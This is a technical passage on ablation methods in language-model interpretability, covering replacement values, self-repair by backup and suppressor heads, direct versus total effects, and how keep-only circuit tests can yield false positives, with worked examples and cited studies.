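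No single replacement does the least damage in every model. With half of the attention entries in Mistral 7B overwritten, Pochinkov and colleagues measured an accuracy of 17.9–27.0% when the values came from random inputs, far below the accuracy with constants. In RoBERTa, with 90% of the entries overwritten, values from strings of random tokens gave the lowest loss of any method. The inputs in these tests were random characters, random tokens or machine-generated text, so the Mistral result is weak evidence about resampling from well-matched prompts.

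### Choosing a replacement

The most useful way to choose is to decide what the component should lose and what it should keep.

| Question | Replacement |
|---|---|
| How would this network behave with the part deleted? | Zero |
| Does the component matter beyond what it adds to any text? | Mean over ordinary text |
| Given that the model is doing this task, does the component's response to the particular prompt matter? | Mean over prompts for the task |
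| Does the component carry the one detail that differs between two prompts? | Value from a paired counterfactual prompt |
| Does the component matter only through a stated property of the input? | Values from inputs that share the property, as in causal scrubbing |
| How little damage could losing the component's information about the prompt do? | Fitted constant |

Miller and colleagues conclude that a set of prompts has no single correct circuit until the researcher also specifies how to ablate the rest of the model. Their example is again the task with John and Mary. If the rest of the model is set to zero, the circuit must include the components that determine that a name comes next. If it is instead replaced with averages from similar prompts that supply this signal, the circuit only has to choose between the names.

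This view explains many of the disagreements, but some choices are still worse than others. Four prompts are too few to estimate well what a task's prompts share, as is one random draw for estimating the effect of losing a component. A researcher can also run a sound test and then claim too much for it. If every replacement value came from a prompt that called for a name, a pass shows that the circuit can pick the right name. Showing that it produces the whole answer requires replacement values that don't already signal that a name is needed.

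## When removal shows little although the component matters

A removal test can understate what a component does, whichever value replaces its activation. The test measures the output after later components have responded to the removal, and their responses often compensate for part of the lost effect. This self-repair can produce false negatives, where the behaviour survives and the researcher wrongly concludes that the component had no part in it.

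### Heads that take over

The first known case came from GPT-2 small on the task with John and Mary. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) found three attention heads that attend mainly to "Mary" and raise the logit of whichever name they attend to. They called these heads name movers. When they replaced the outputs of all three with averages, the logit difference between the two names fell by only 5%, which surprised them.

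Wang and colleagues then looked again for heads that wrote directly to the output, and found some that had contributed little before. They called the eight strongest backup name movers. In the intact model, four of these closely resembled the name movers, while the others behaved differently, including two that copied both names about equally. A researcher who ran only the removal test would have dismissed the three heads that contribute most directly to the right answer.

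Wang and colleagues guessed that the backups came from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found self-repair in a language model trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the only cause. The model had 7 billion parameters and 32 layers. On 1,209 factual prompts, they replaced the whole output of one attention layer at a time with that layer's output on other prompts. They measured how much each later layer contributed to the logit of the model's top token before and after the replacement.

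In one example, removing attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute much more, while the other attention layers barely changed. Some later MLP blocks had been lowering the token's logit, and after the removal they lowered it less. For layers in the middle of the network, these two changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) extended the test to single heads and ordinary text, using models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama families. For many heads in later layers, the rest of the model made up for part of the loss on average, but the amount varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes the repair exceeded the loss, so removing the head raised the correct token's logit. Because the amount varies so much, researchers cannot correct a removal result by a standard factor.

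Both studies used resampled values, so self-repair is not just a side effect of writing zeros. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026), a study of model compression, also reports self-repair without any ablation. Storing the weights of selected heads at low precision weakened the heads but left them running, and other components still compensated for part of the loss.

### Where the repair comes from

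Some of the repair comes from the final normalisation, which scales up what remains when a removal makes the residual stream shorter. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this offsets about 30% of a head's direct contribution, averaged over many layers. The estimate is rough because it covers only the 2% of tokens to which each head contributed most, and because they capped each token's percentage between 0 and 100 after finding the uncapped averages too extreme to interpret. In places they also describe the figure as 30% of the repair, which would be a smaller amount. If a head contributes 1 logit and the model makes up half of it, the normalisation would offset 0.3 logits under the first description and 0.15 under the second.

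Zero-ablation increases the part of the repair that comes from normalisation. When the output of one head in Pythia-160M was replaced with resampled values, normalisation amplified the remaining logits on 91% of the tokens examined. The figure was 99% with means and 100% with zeros. Zeroing another head, in the last layer where only normalisation could compensate, sometimes raised the correct token's logit even though the head had been supporting that token.

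The rest comes from later components changing their output. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) explains how GPT-2 small's two negative name movers, heads 10.7 and 11.10, contribute. Head 10.7 lowers the logit of a token if earlier components already predict it and it has appeared in the text. Removing the name movers weakens the prediction of "Mary", so head 10.7 suppresses it less. When McDougall and colleagues added up the changes in all the later heads, the two negative name movers accounted for 39% of the repair. Backup heads attend less to a name that the name movers have already copied, so removing the name movers makes them attend to it more and raise its logit.

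A single neuron can also replace a sizeable share of a removed head's contribution. In Llama-7B, Rushing and Nanda removed one head and found that the strongest repairing neuron in the final MLP block replaced at least 10% of the head's contribution in more than 40% of cases. But these neurons change with the prompt. In a similar test on Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten strongest repairers on more than 16% of the tokens, so researchers can't rely on one list of backup neurons for a head across all prompts.

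How much each source contributes to the repair also depends on how much of the model is removed. With ten heads zeroed in GPT-2 XL, *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* measured 0.97 logits of repair. Larger contributions from other heads and MLP blocks supplied 0.51 of this, and the rest came from weaker copy suppression and normalisation. With twenty or more heads zeroed, the larger contributions from other heads and MLP blocks supplied at least twice as much repair as weaker copy suppression did.

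Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, dispute that removal switches anything on. They studied four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters that judged whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for more than half of the verdict. They changed these neurons' values in steps instead of deleting the neurons, going from the values on a true statement to those on a matching false one, or the reverse, and measured how later components responded.

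Most responses were close to a straight line, whereas a component that switched on only after the signal disappeared would stay flat at first and then rise. Of the 81 later components that Ahmad and colleagues tested, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those worked against the main neurons. Seven of the ten heads they could test in GPT-2 small's circuit for John and Mary sentences behaved in the same way. They conclude that apparent repair is the release of opposition that was already present.

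This is good evidence that the dependence exists in the intact model. It doesn't show that later components only stop opposing the answer, because under a linear relationship they can also go from opposing it to supporting it. The figure of 52 isn't representative of whole models, since Ahmad and colleagues chose components whose weights promote or suppress words for truth and falsity. They attribute at most 4.5% of the response to normalisation, possibly because they replaced one natural value with another, which should change the length of the residual stream less than a deletion does.

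In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found related behaviour in ordinary runs. In five of seven model families, many layers partly reversed what the previous layer had written. When the researchers scaled down the earlier layer's output, the reversal shrank roughly in proportion, and when they removed that output entirely, the next layer sometimes added to the residual stream in the direction of the missing output. GPT-2 doesn't show this pattern, so the repair Wang and colleagues observed must have another source.

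Nobody has established why models repair themselves. Rushing and Nanda suggest that many layers reduce the error remaining in the current prediction, so a later head can make up for what an earlier head failed to do. They support this with the finding that backup name movers started copying names when given the residual stream that the name movers normally receive. However, models don't seem to compensate for the loss of some basic heads, such as those that attend to the previous token, which is evidence against the idea.

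### Direct and total effect

To measure how much a removal test misses, a researcher can remove the component twice:

1. Zero it while holding every later head, MLP block and normalisation factor at its value from the intact run. The fall in the logit difference is the direct effect, D.
2. Zero it again and let everything later recompute. The fall is now the total effect, T, which is what an ordinary removal test measures.

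The amount compensated for is D − T. With zero-ablation, the first run isn't strictly needed, because D equals the component's direct contribution to the logit difference.

Suppose a head adds 2 logits to the target's lead over the only alternative, and one later component changes its output when the head is removed. That component could be a backup, which contributes only when the head is absent, or a suppressor, which lowers the target's logit only while the head is raising it.

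| Later component | Run | Head | Later component's contribution | Everything else | Target's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backup | Intact | 2.0 | 0 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| Backup | Head zeroed, rest frozen | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Backup | Head zeroed, rest free | 0 | 1.4 | 1.0 | 2.4 |
| Suppressor | Intact | 2.0 | −1.4 | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| Suppressor | Head zeroed, rest frozen | 0 | −1.4 | 2.4 | 1.0 |
| Suppressor | Head zeroed, rest free | 0 | 0 | 2.4 | 2.4 |

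In both cases D is 2.0 and T is 0.6, so the reaction offsets 70% of the loss. The target's probability falls from 0.95 to 0.73 with the later component frozen, but only to 0.92 with it free. An ordinary removal test leaves the later component free, so it would give a probability difference of 0.04.

Comparing D with T can't distinguish a backup from a suppressor, but zeroing the head and the later component together can. If the later component is a backup, the lead falls by 2.0, which means the original removal test missed most of what the head was doing. If it is a suppressor, the lead falls by only 0.6. The two together never added more than that, so the small total effect is a fair measure of what the model gained from the head.

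The direct effect leaves out everything a component does through later components, so it doesn't measure the component's true importance either. In the earliest layers, McGrath and colleagues found large total effects and almost no direct effect. D − T is then negative, because the removal also disrupts later components that depend on the removed one. Repair by later components can partly cancel this further damage, so a difference near zero doesn't show that later components didn't react.

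Removing a set of components together can also lower the target's logit by less than the sum of their contributions. In the GPT-2-style model that Oskin studied, the logit fell by only 42–50% of that sum. Even with the top 64 components zeroed, the shortfall was still about half.

These percentages are for the raw logit. In GPT-2 the ratio was negative, which would suggest that removing the components that most strongly support the target helped it. The logit difference is therefore a safer measure of repair.

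### Removing the backups as well

The most direct remedy is to remove the suspected backups together with the component. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, repeated the experiment on GPT-2 small using zero-ablation. Removing the three name movers changed the logit difference by only 0.28, from a starting value of 2.57. Removing them along with the eight known backups did 1.9 times as much damage as the separate effects added together.

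The difficulty is knowing which components to add. Gong and colleagues prove that a completely inactive backup can look exactly like an irrelevant component in the intact model, with the same activation, the same gradient and no effect when removed alone. Their method therefore measures each candidate u twice, once with the original set S running and once with S removed, and ranks candidates by

$$\mathrm{growth}(u) = E(u \text{ removed, given } S \text{ removed}) - E(u \text{ removed alone})$$

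where E is the size of the change in the model's output. In the example above, the backup's effect grows from nothing to 1.4 logits, while the suppressor's shrinks from 1.4 to nothing, so only the backup gets a positive score.

On GPT-2 small, this ranking placed a randomly chosen known backup above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time. The best ranking based only on the intact model did so 67% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. When Gong and colleagues removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the figure dropped to 40%, so the ranking was specifically detecting backups for the name movers. The 94% somewhat overstates the ranking's accuracy, because Wang and colleagues had identified the backups by how they behaved after the same removal.

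In a second experiment, Gong and colleagues tested whether the selected heads were responsible for the repair. They removed the name movers and froze the selected heads at the values they had in the intact model, and the logit difference dropped sharply. A researcher can use the same test on any suspected backup.

Removing sets of components as well as single ones also helps when the backups are unknown. In networks trained to sort, *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats* (2026) found that removing single components of one group lowered accuracy by an average of 3.1%, while removing the whole group lowered it by 43.8%. The joint loss is therefore about 14 times the average loss from a single component. The paper describes it as 14 times what the individual results predict, but it should be compared with the sum of the individual losses, which gives a smaller ratio. A joint removal also needs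 a matched random control.

Wang and colleagues also checked proposed circuits by removing the same heads from the circuit and the full model, then comparing the two. A circuit that included the name movers but not the backups came within 0.1 of the full model's logit difference of 3.56. But when the researchers removed the name movers from both, the full model scored much higher than the circuit because it still had the backups. Even their circuit of 26 heads, which includes the backups, failed the hardest version of this check. A search found a set of heads whose removal left the circuit and the model 3.09 logits apart, so components outside the circuit must also be able to contribute.

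Single removals are still useful. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that if the model repairs 70% of a large effect, the remaining 30% is usually still easy to see. Rushing and Nanda add that a few components matter far more than the rest, so even a large proportional reduction rarely changes which ones stand out. Single removals are most likely to miss components near the cut-off and components whose loss the model repairs almost completely, such as the name movers.

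### Was the component necessary?

If GPT-2 small still gives "Mary" the higher probability without the name movers, it seems natural to say that they weren't necessary. On this reading, we test necessity by comparing a run of the network with the component to a run without it, and the second run includes any changes that the removal causes in other components. A total effect near zero then means that the component was not necessary, however large its direct effect.

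The other reading concerns what produced the answer in the intact run. Suppose a hospital's lights run on mains electricity, and a generator will start if the mains fail. The mains supply isn't necessary for the lights to be on, but it is the reason they are on now. McGrath and colleagues ask whether responsibility belongs to the layer that acts in the intact network or to the parts that compensate for its removal, and suggest using Joseph Halpern's theory of actual causality to answer this.

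Roughly, Halpern's theory counts something as a cause if the outcome would have been different without it while certain other things stayed as they actually were. For example, if a backup generator stays off, as it was while the mains worked, cutting the mains puts the lights out. The equivalent test in a network is to freeze the backup components at their intact values and then remove the component being tested. The name movers count as causes by this test, since the logit difference drops sharply when the backups can't react.

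Freezing doesn't settle every case. In the OR circuit, B is already on in the intact run, so freezing it keeps the output on without A. Under this test, neither A nor B is a cause alone, although the two together are. The neurons behind "mirror" may be redundant in the same way. With a suppressor, freezing overstates the head's importance, because the suppressor stays at −1.4 after the head that caused that value is removed.

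A defender of the first reading can also object that the frozen network is artificial. The drop is measured in a state that the model never reaches by itself, with the name movers missing and the backups inactive. This objection matters for predicting what the model will do after the removal, but much less for explaining what it did before.

Rushing and Nanda leave open what the "true effect" of a perfectly repaired component is. It depends on what the researcher wants to know. A researcher trying to stop a model from giving an answer needs the total effect, because removing the name movers achieves little if other heads replace them. But it would be wrong to leave the name movers out of an explanation of how the intact model arrived at "Mary".

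## When a small kept set passes for the wrong reason

A keep-only test can produce a false positive, where the kept set gives the right answer and the researcher wrongly concludes that the intact model gets it the same way. This is most likely when the researcher found the kept set by searching through many candidates, because only one of them has to produce the right output.

### Scores above 1

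A kept set that outperforms the full model is a warning sign. This happened in Hanna and Mueller's garden-path study. In one of their examples, "After the politician signed the bill", a comma fits next if the politician signed the bill, and "was" fits if "the bill" begins the main clause. In "The guitarist knew the song", a full stop and "was" separate the two readings in the same way. Hanna and Mueller zeroed the features outside each circuit and computed a normalised score from the difference between the two continuations' logits.

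| Sentence | Model | Features in the circuit | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| "After the politician signed the bill" | Pythia-70M | 65 | 3.48 |
| "After the politician signed the bill" | Gemma-2-2B | 182 | 0.23 |
| "The guitarist knew the song" | Pythia-70M | 155 | 0.20 |
| "The guitarist knew the song" | Gemma-2-2B | 179 | 0.07 |

A score of 3.48 means that the circuit moved the logit difference about three and a half times as far from its floor as the full model did. Hanna and Mueller attribute this to the circuit lacking many of the features that favour the comma, which left the features favouring "was" with less to offset them. They had kept strong features of both kinds, but many weaker ones fell below their cut-off. As they lowered the cut-off, the score moved slowly and unevenly towards 1. It took many hundreds of features in Pythia and more than a thousand in Gemma to bring the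 score close to 1.

Averaging a separate ratio for each sentence may also have inflated the score, if the full model stayed close to its floor on a few of them.

A score of 3.48 is further from the ideal of 1 than 0.07 is, although it looks better to a reader who assumes higher is better. Even a score of exactly 1 can mislead, because a score that rises and falls as features are added may pass through 1 when the missing contributions happen to cancel out.

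### Errors that cancel

Suppose a model should continue "When Leo ran to the beach," with "he" and "When Mia ran to the beach," with "she". Four components contribute to the lead of "he" over "she", in logits:

| Component | Leo | Mia |
|---|---|---|
| A | +4 | −4 |
| B | −3 | −3 |
| C | +2 | +2 |
| D | −1 | −1 |
| Total | +2 | −6 |

Only A responds to the name. On the prompt about Leo, the intact model gives "he" a probability of 0.88 (treating the two pronouns as the only options). Keeping only C also gives 0.88, because the contributions of A, B and D add up to zero. Keeping only A gives 0.98. A search for the set that best matches the model on this prompt would therefore choose C over A, even though C also favours "he" for Mia.

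With more components, it becomes hard to avoid subsets that match the full model's result by coincidence. Twenty components have about a million subsets. If the subsets' total contributions all lie between −50 and 50 logits, an interval one logit wide contains about 10,000 of them on average. Searching over many prompts helps because the errors then have to cancel on every prompt. But contributions that stay the same from prompt to prompt can still do so, and this is more likely when the prompts are built from one template. Zeroing also makes a match easier to find because it can remove all the components that push against an answer.

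### Ablating any subset

An ordinary keep-only test ablates everything outside the kept set at once, which is only one of many possible patterns. With C kept, there are eight ways to leave some, all or none of the other three components running on the prompt about Leo:

| Left running with C | Lead of "he" | Probability of "he" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 0.88 |
| A | 6 | 1.00 |
| B | −1 | 0.27 |
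| D | 1 | 0.73 |
| A and B | 3 | 0.95 |
| A and D | 5 | 0.99 |
| B and D | −2 | 0.12 |
| A, B and D | 2 | 0.88 |

The first row is the keep-only test and the last is the intact model. If A, B and D were irrelevant, every row would show 0.88, but the average is 0.73 and the lowest value is 0.12.

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, turn this into a requirement. The model should produce the same output when any combination of its unimportant parts is ablated, fully or partly. They apply this requirement to weights instead of activations, splitting each weight matrix into a sum of very simple matrices called subcomponents. A four-layer language model with 67 million parameters had about 10,000 subcomponents in use, of which about 205 counted as important at an average position in a text.

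A second network assigns each subcomponent c an importance g_c between 0 and 1 for the current input. The researchers then multiply the subcomponent by a mask:

$$m_c = g_c + (1 - g_c)\,r_c, \qquad 0 \le r_c \le 1$$

If g_c is 1, the subcomponent always runs at full strength. If g_c is 0, its strength can be anything from 0 to 1, depending on r_c. Ideally, the output stays the same for every choice of the r values. An ordinary keep-only test checks only the case where every r is 0.

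Nobody can test every combination, so Bushnaq and colleagues choose them in two ways. For random masks, they draw each r uniformly between 0 and 1. For worst-case masks, an optimiser adjusts the r values to maximise the difference from the intact model's output, usually measured by KL divergence.

An imaginary decomposition that works like a lookup table shows why passing the keep-only test isn't enough. For every input in a dataset, someone invents a separate set of weights that gives the model's output on that input, and labels it important there and unimportant everywhere else. One extra part makes the whole collection add up to the real weights. Each input's set passes the keep-only test on that input, but none of them shows how the model works or what it would do on new inputs. Leaving some of the supposedly unimportant parts running exposes the problem, because they interfere with the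 answer.

The requirement also lets researchers combine explanations. If one set of parts explains the output on one prompt and another set explains it on a second, keeping both sets should still give the right output on both prompts. This may not hold for two sets that each pass an ordinary keep-only test.

### Six parts that seemed to be enough

For the text "The princess lost", the intact model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. Bushnaq and colleagues searched for the subcomponents behind this prediction, once with an ordinary keep-only test and once with both random and worst-case masks. The table shows the probability of "her" for each resulting set.

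| Set | Everything else off | Random masks | Worst-case masks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 subcomponents | 0.895 | 0.969 | below 0.0005 |
| 150 subcomponents | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |

The six subcomponents had a plausible interpretation. Four carried information about femaleness from "princess" to the next position, and two responded to the verb "lost" by favouring a pronoun. They are sufficient for "her" when all the others are off. But the worst-case result shows that the other subcomponents can overturn the prediction, so the six don't explain how the intact model predicts "her". Bushnaq and colleagues say the small set leaves out the parts that suppress other answers.

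Both sets also gave "her" a higher probability than the intact model did. The search partly caused this, because it rewarded a high probability for "her" and had no penalty for exceeding 0.586.

Random masks did not reveal the problem with the small set, probably because they leave helpful and harmful parts running at about half strength on average, which preserves much of the cancellation between them. A set selected using random masks alone had 14 subcomponents, and its probability also fell below 0.0005 in the worst case.

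In a second example, the keep-only test agreed with an ordinary removal test only when it used worst-case masks. After "< u , v", the intact model gives the closing bracket ">" a probability of 0.547. Removing a group of attention subcomponents in layer 1 from the intact model lowered this to 0.015, so the group was clearly necessary. Yet when the researchers removed the same group from a kept set with everything else off, the probability stayed at about 1. With worst-case masks, it fell to 0.021.

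### Whether the worst case is too strict

Worst-case masks can also make a good explanation fail the test. Suppose 10,000 inactive parts each add 0.01 logits of noise, with random signs. Their total is typically about 1 logit in either direction. An optimiser that switches off only the positive contributions leaves a total of about −50, which would overturn almost any prediction. Bushnaq and colleagues describe a similar theoretical case and say they would still like to call such parts unimportant.

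To stop the optimiser from exploiting the noise on one text, they usually make it use the same r values for a whole batch of texts. This is impossible for a single prompt, so they let it adjust only the subcomponents that their method had already marked as active on that prompt. The six-part set failed after only four optimisation steps under this restriction, which makes noise a less likely explanation for the failure but doesn't rule it out.

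The result depends on how long the optimiser runs. For the decomposition as a whole, the divergence from the intact model was 0.83 after 20 steps, 3.84 after 80 and 40.2 after 320. Bushnaq and colleagues have no firm rule for how much robustness to require. They suggest considering which combinations of parts a researcher might want to ablate, for example to erase a model's knowledge of biology, and checking that the explanation holds for those.

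Each step needs a forward and a backward pass. This is manageable when checking one finished circuit, but the search for the 150-subcomponent set ran for 2,000 rounds with four worst-case steps in each. That is about 8,000 steps for a single prediction. The result is also harder to understand. Bushnaq and colleagues traced the main pathways among the 150 subcomponents and did not try to explain the rest.

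### The dispute over weight-sparse circuits

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained models on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero, about 999 in every 1,000 in the sparsest models. Each neuron then has only a few connections, which should make circuits easier to read. They wrote 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit with a loss of 0.15, or a probability of about 0.86 for the right answer. They set everything outside the circuit to its average over the training data.

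These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same overall performance. The circuit for closing strings had 12 nodes. A node is a single neuron, an attention channel, or a point where a layer reads or writes one entry of the residual stream. Gao and colleagues claimed that their circuits were necessary as well as sufficient, because ablating only the circuit's nodes severely damaged performance.

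They also used one circuit to predict a failure. The circuit appeared to measure how deeply lists were nested by averaging a signal from opening brackets over the whole text, so a long list should dilute the signal. The full model did begin to close nested lists wrongly when they were long. This is stronger evidence than the circuit's keep-only score because it comes from the intact model's behaviour on new inputs.

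Gao and colleagues acknowledged that mean ablation is an imperfect measure of faithfulness and that full confidence would require some form of causal scrubbing. Their search also left in unnecessary nodes, which they removed by hand. They chose the three circuits they interpreted in detail because the circuits looked simple.

In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, Drori repeated the approach on two-layer models trained on simple stories. Sparse models again usually had smaller circuits. Drori then changed the pronoun task into a nonsensical one, where the correct next word after "when rita went to the woods," was "when", or "is" if the name was male. The search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that did this with a loss below 0.05, equivalent to a probability above 0.95. The nonsensical task was harder than the real one, which needed about 10 nodes, but 30 is still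 a very small circuit for a task the model had no reason to learn.

Circuits for the real tasks also differed from the model internally. One attention head attended strongly to the name in the intact model but equally to every word in the circuit, where it still got the right answer because the search had kept only channels that respond to names. In another circuit, a node indicated the gender of the first name in the sentence, but in the intact model its activation at the final word did not depend on that name.

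The clearest failure involved sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him". Every prompt in the search had one male and one female name, so a circuit could succeed by choosing the pronoun that matched the first name's gender or the one opposite to the second's. Drori ran the search 100 times, and 77 runs reached a low enough loss. Many of the resulting circuits gave the right pronoun almost no probability when both names had the same gender. Counting only "him" and "her", the intact model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 0.81 on those prompts, so it could not have been using the second rule.

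The final normalisation may be part of the problem, because it can amplify a pruned model's few small contributions into a confident answer. When Drori held the normalisation at its values from the intact model, the circuits that reached the same loss were much larger. These circuits generalised better in one of two models but worse in the other, so this does not fully solve the problem.

These results don't show that Gao and colleagues' circuits are wrong. Drori used different models and tasks, and replaced activations with zeros because this usually gave smaller circuits. Drori later wrote that using averages might have given more faithful circuits, but with about 100 more nodes for the pronoun task. The criticism is of the search method and leaves open whether sparse training is useful. The results do show that a circuit can be small, accurate and easy to interpret while misrepresenting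 the model. The removal results and the successful prediction about long lists therefore matter more to Gao and colleagues' case than the size of their circuits.

A commenter on the post, apparently someone involved in the original work, praised the evidence that nodes behave differently after pruning. They were surprised that zero-ablation gave smaller circuits, because they had generally found the opposite in their own experiments.

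### Checking a kept set

Testing on new prompts helps most when the prompts distinguish between possible explanations. Sentences with two names of the same gender exposed Drori's faulty circuits, which more sentences with one male and one female name would not have done. The six subcomponents for "princess" failed with worst-case masks but still predicted "her" after a similar prompt, "The lady lost". Bushnaq and colleagues found another six for "The prince lost", and trying the opposite case, as with C in the example, revealed that these predicted "his" even when the text was about a princess. *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable* extends testing from single tasks to the full training distribution, because a component may do different things on different inputs.

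Comparing each kept component's activation in the ablated and intact models is an additional check that takes little compute. If a node tracks gender only after pruning, the circuit can't explain how the intact model tracks it. Ablation can alter a component's scale without changing its role, so a changed activation doesn't necessarily invalidate a circuit. A change in what the component responds to is stronger evidence against the circuit.

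Removing the same set from the full model can show that the set isn't necessary for the behaviour, but this test misses some false positives. Removing C on the prompt about Leo lowers the probability of "he" from 0.88 to 0.50, so C passes both tests on that prompt even though it doesn't respond to the name. For the nonsense task, it is better to first check whether the intact model produces the strange continuation, because if it doesn't, there is no behaviour for the circuit to explain.

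The measure should penalise a kept set for overshooting as well as for falling short. A researcher can take the absolute difference from the intact model on each prompt and then average, or use KL divergence. Averaging the scores before taking the difference would make a score of 0.5 on one prompt and 1.5 on another look perfect. In the example, keeping only A puts the lead off by 2 logits on both prompts. Keeping only C gives exactly the right lead for Leo but is off by 8 for Mia, an average error of 4. The absolute error favours A only if the test includes both names.

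*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) develops statistical tests for three properties of a circuit: it should perform like the full model, the model should lose the behaviour without it, and it should contain nothing unnecessary. The first test compares the circuit and the model prompt by prompt. If the two are equivalent, each should do better than the other about half the time, so a circuit that consistently beats the model fails. The paper applies the tests to six published circuits. Those built into a model by hand met the criteria, while those discovered in trained transformers met them to varying degrees.

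The comparison starts from the assumption that the circuit and the full model are equivalent, so a circuit can pass because there were too few prompts to detect a difference. It also counts wins without measuring their size. With equal numbers of male and female names, a circuit that keeps only A would beat the full model on every male name and lose on every female one. It would pass because it won half the comparisons, even though its lead was off by 2 logits on every name.
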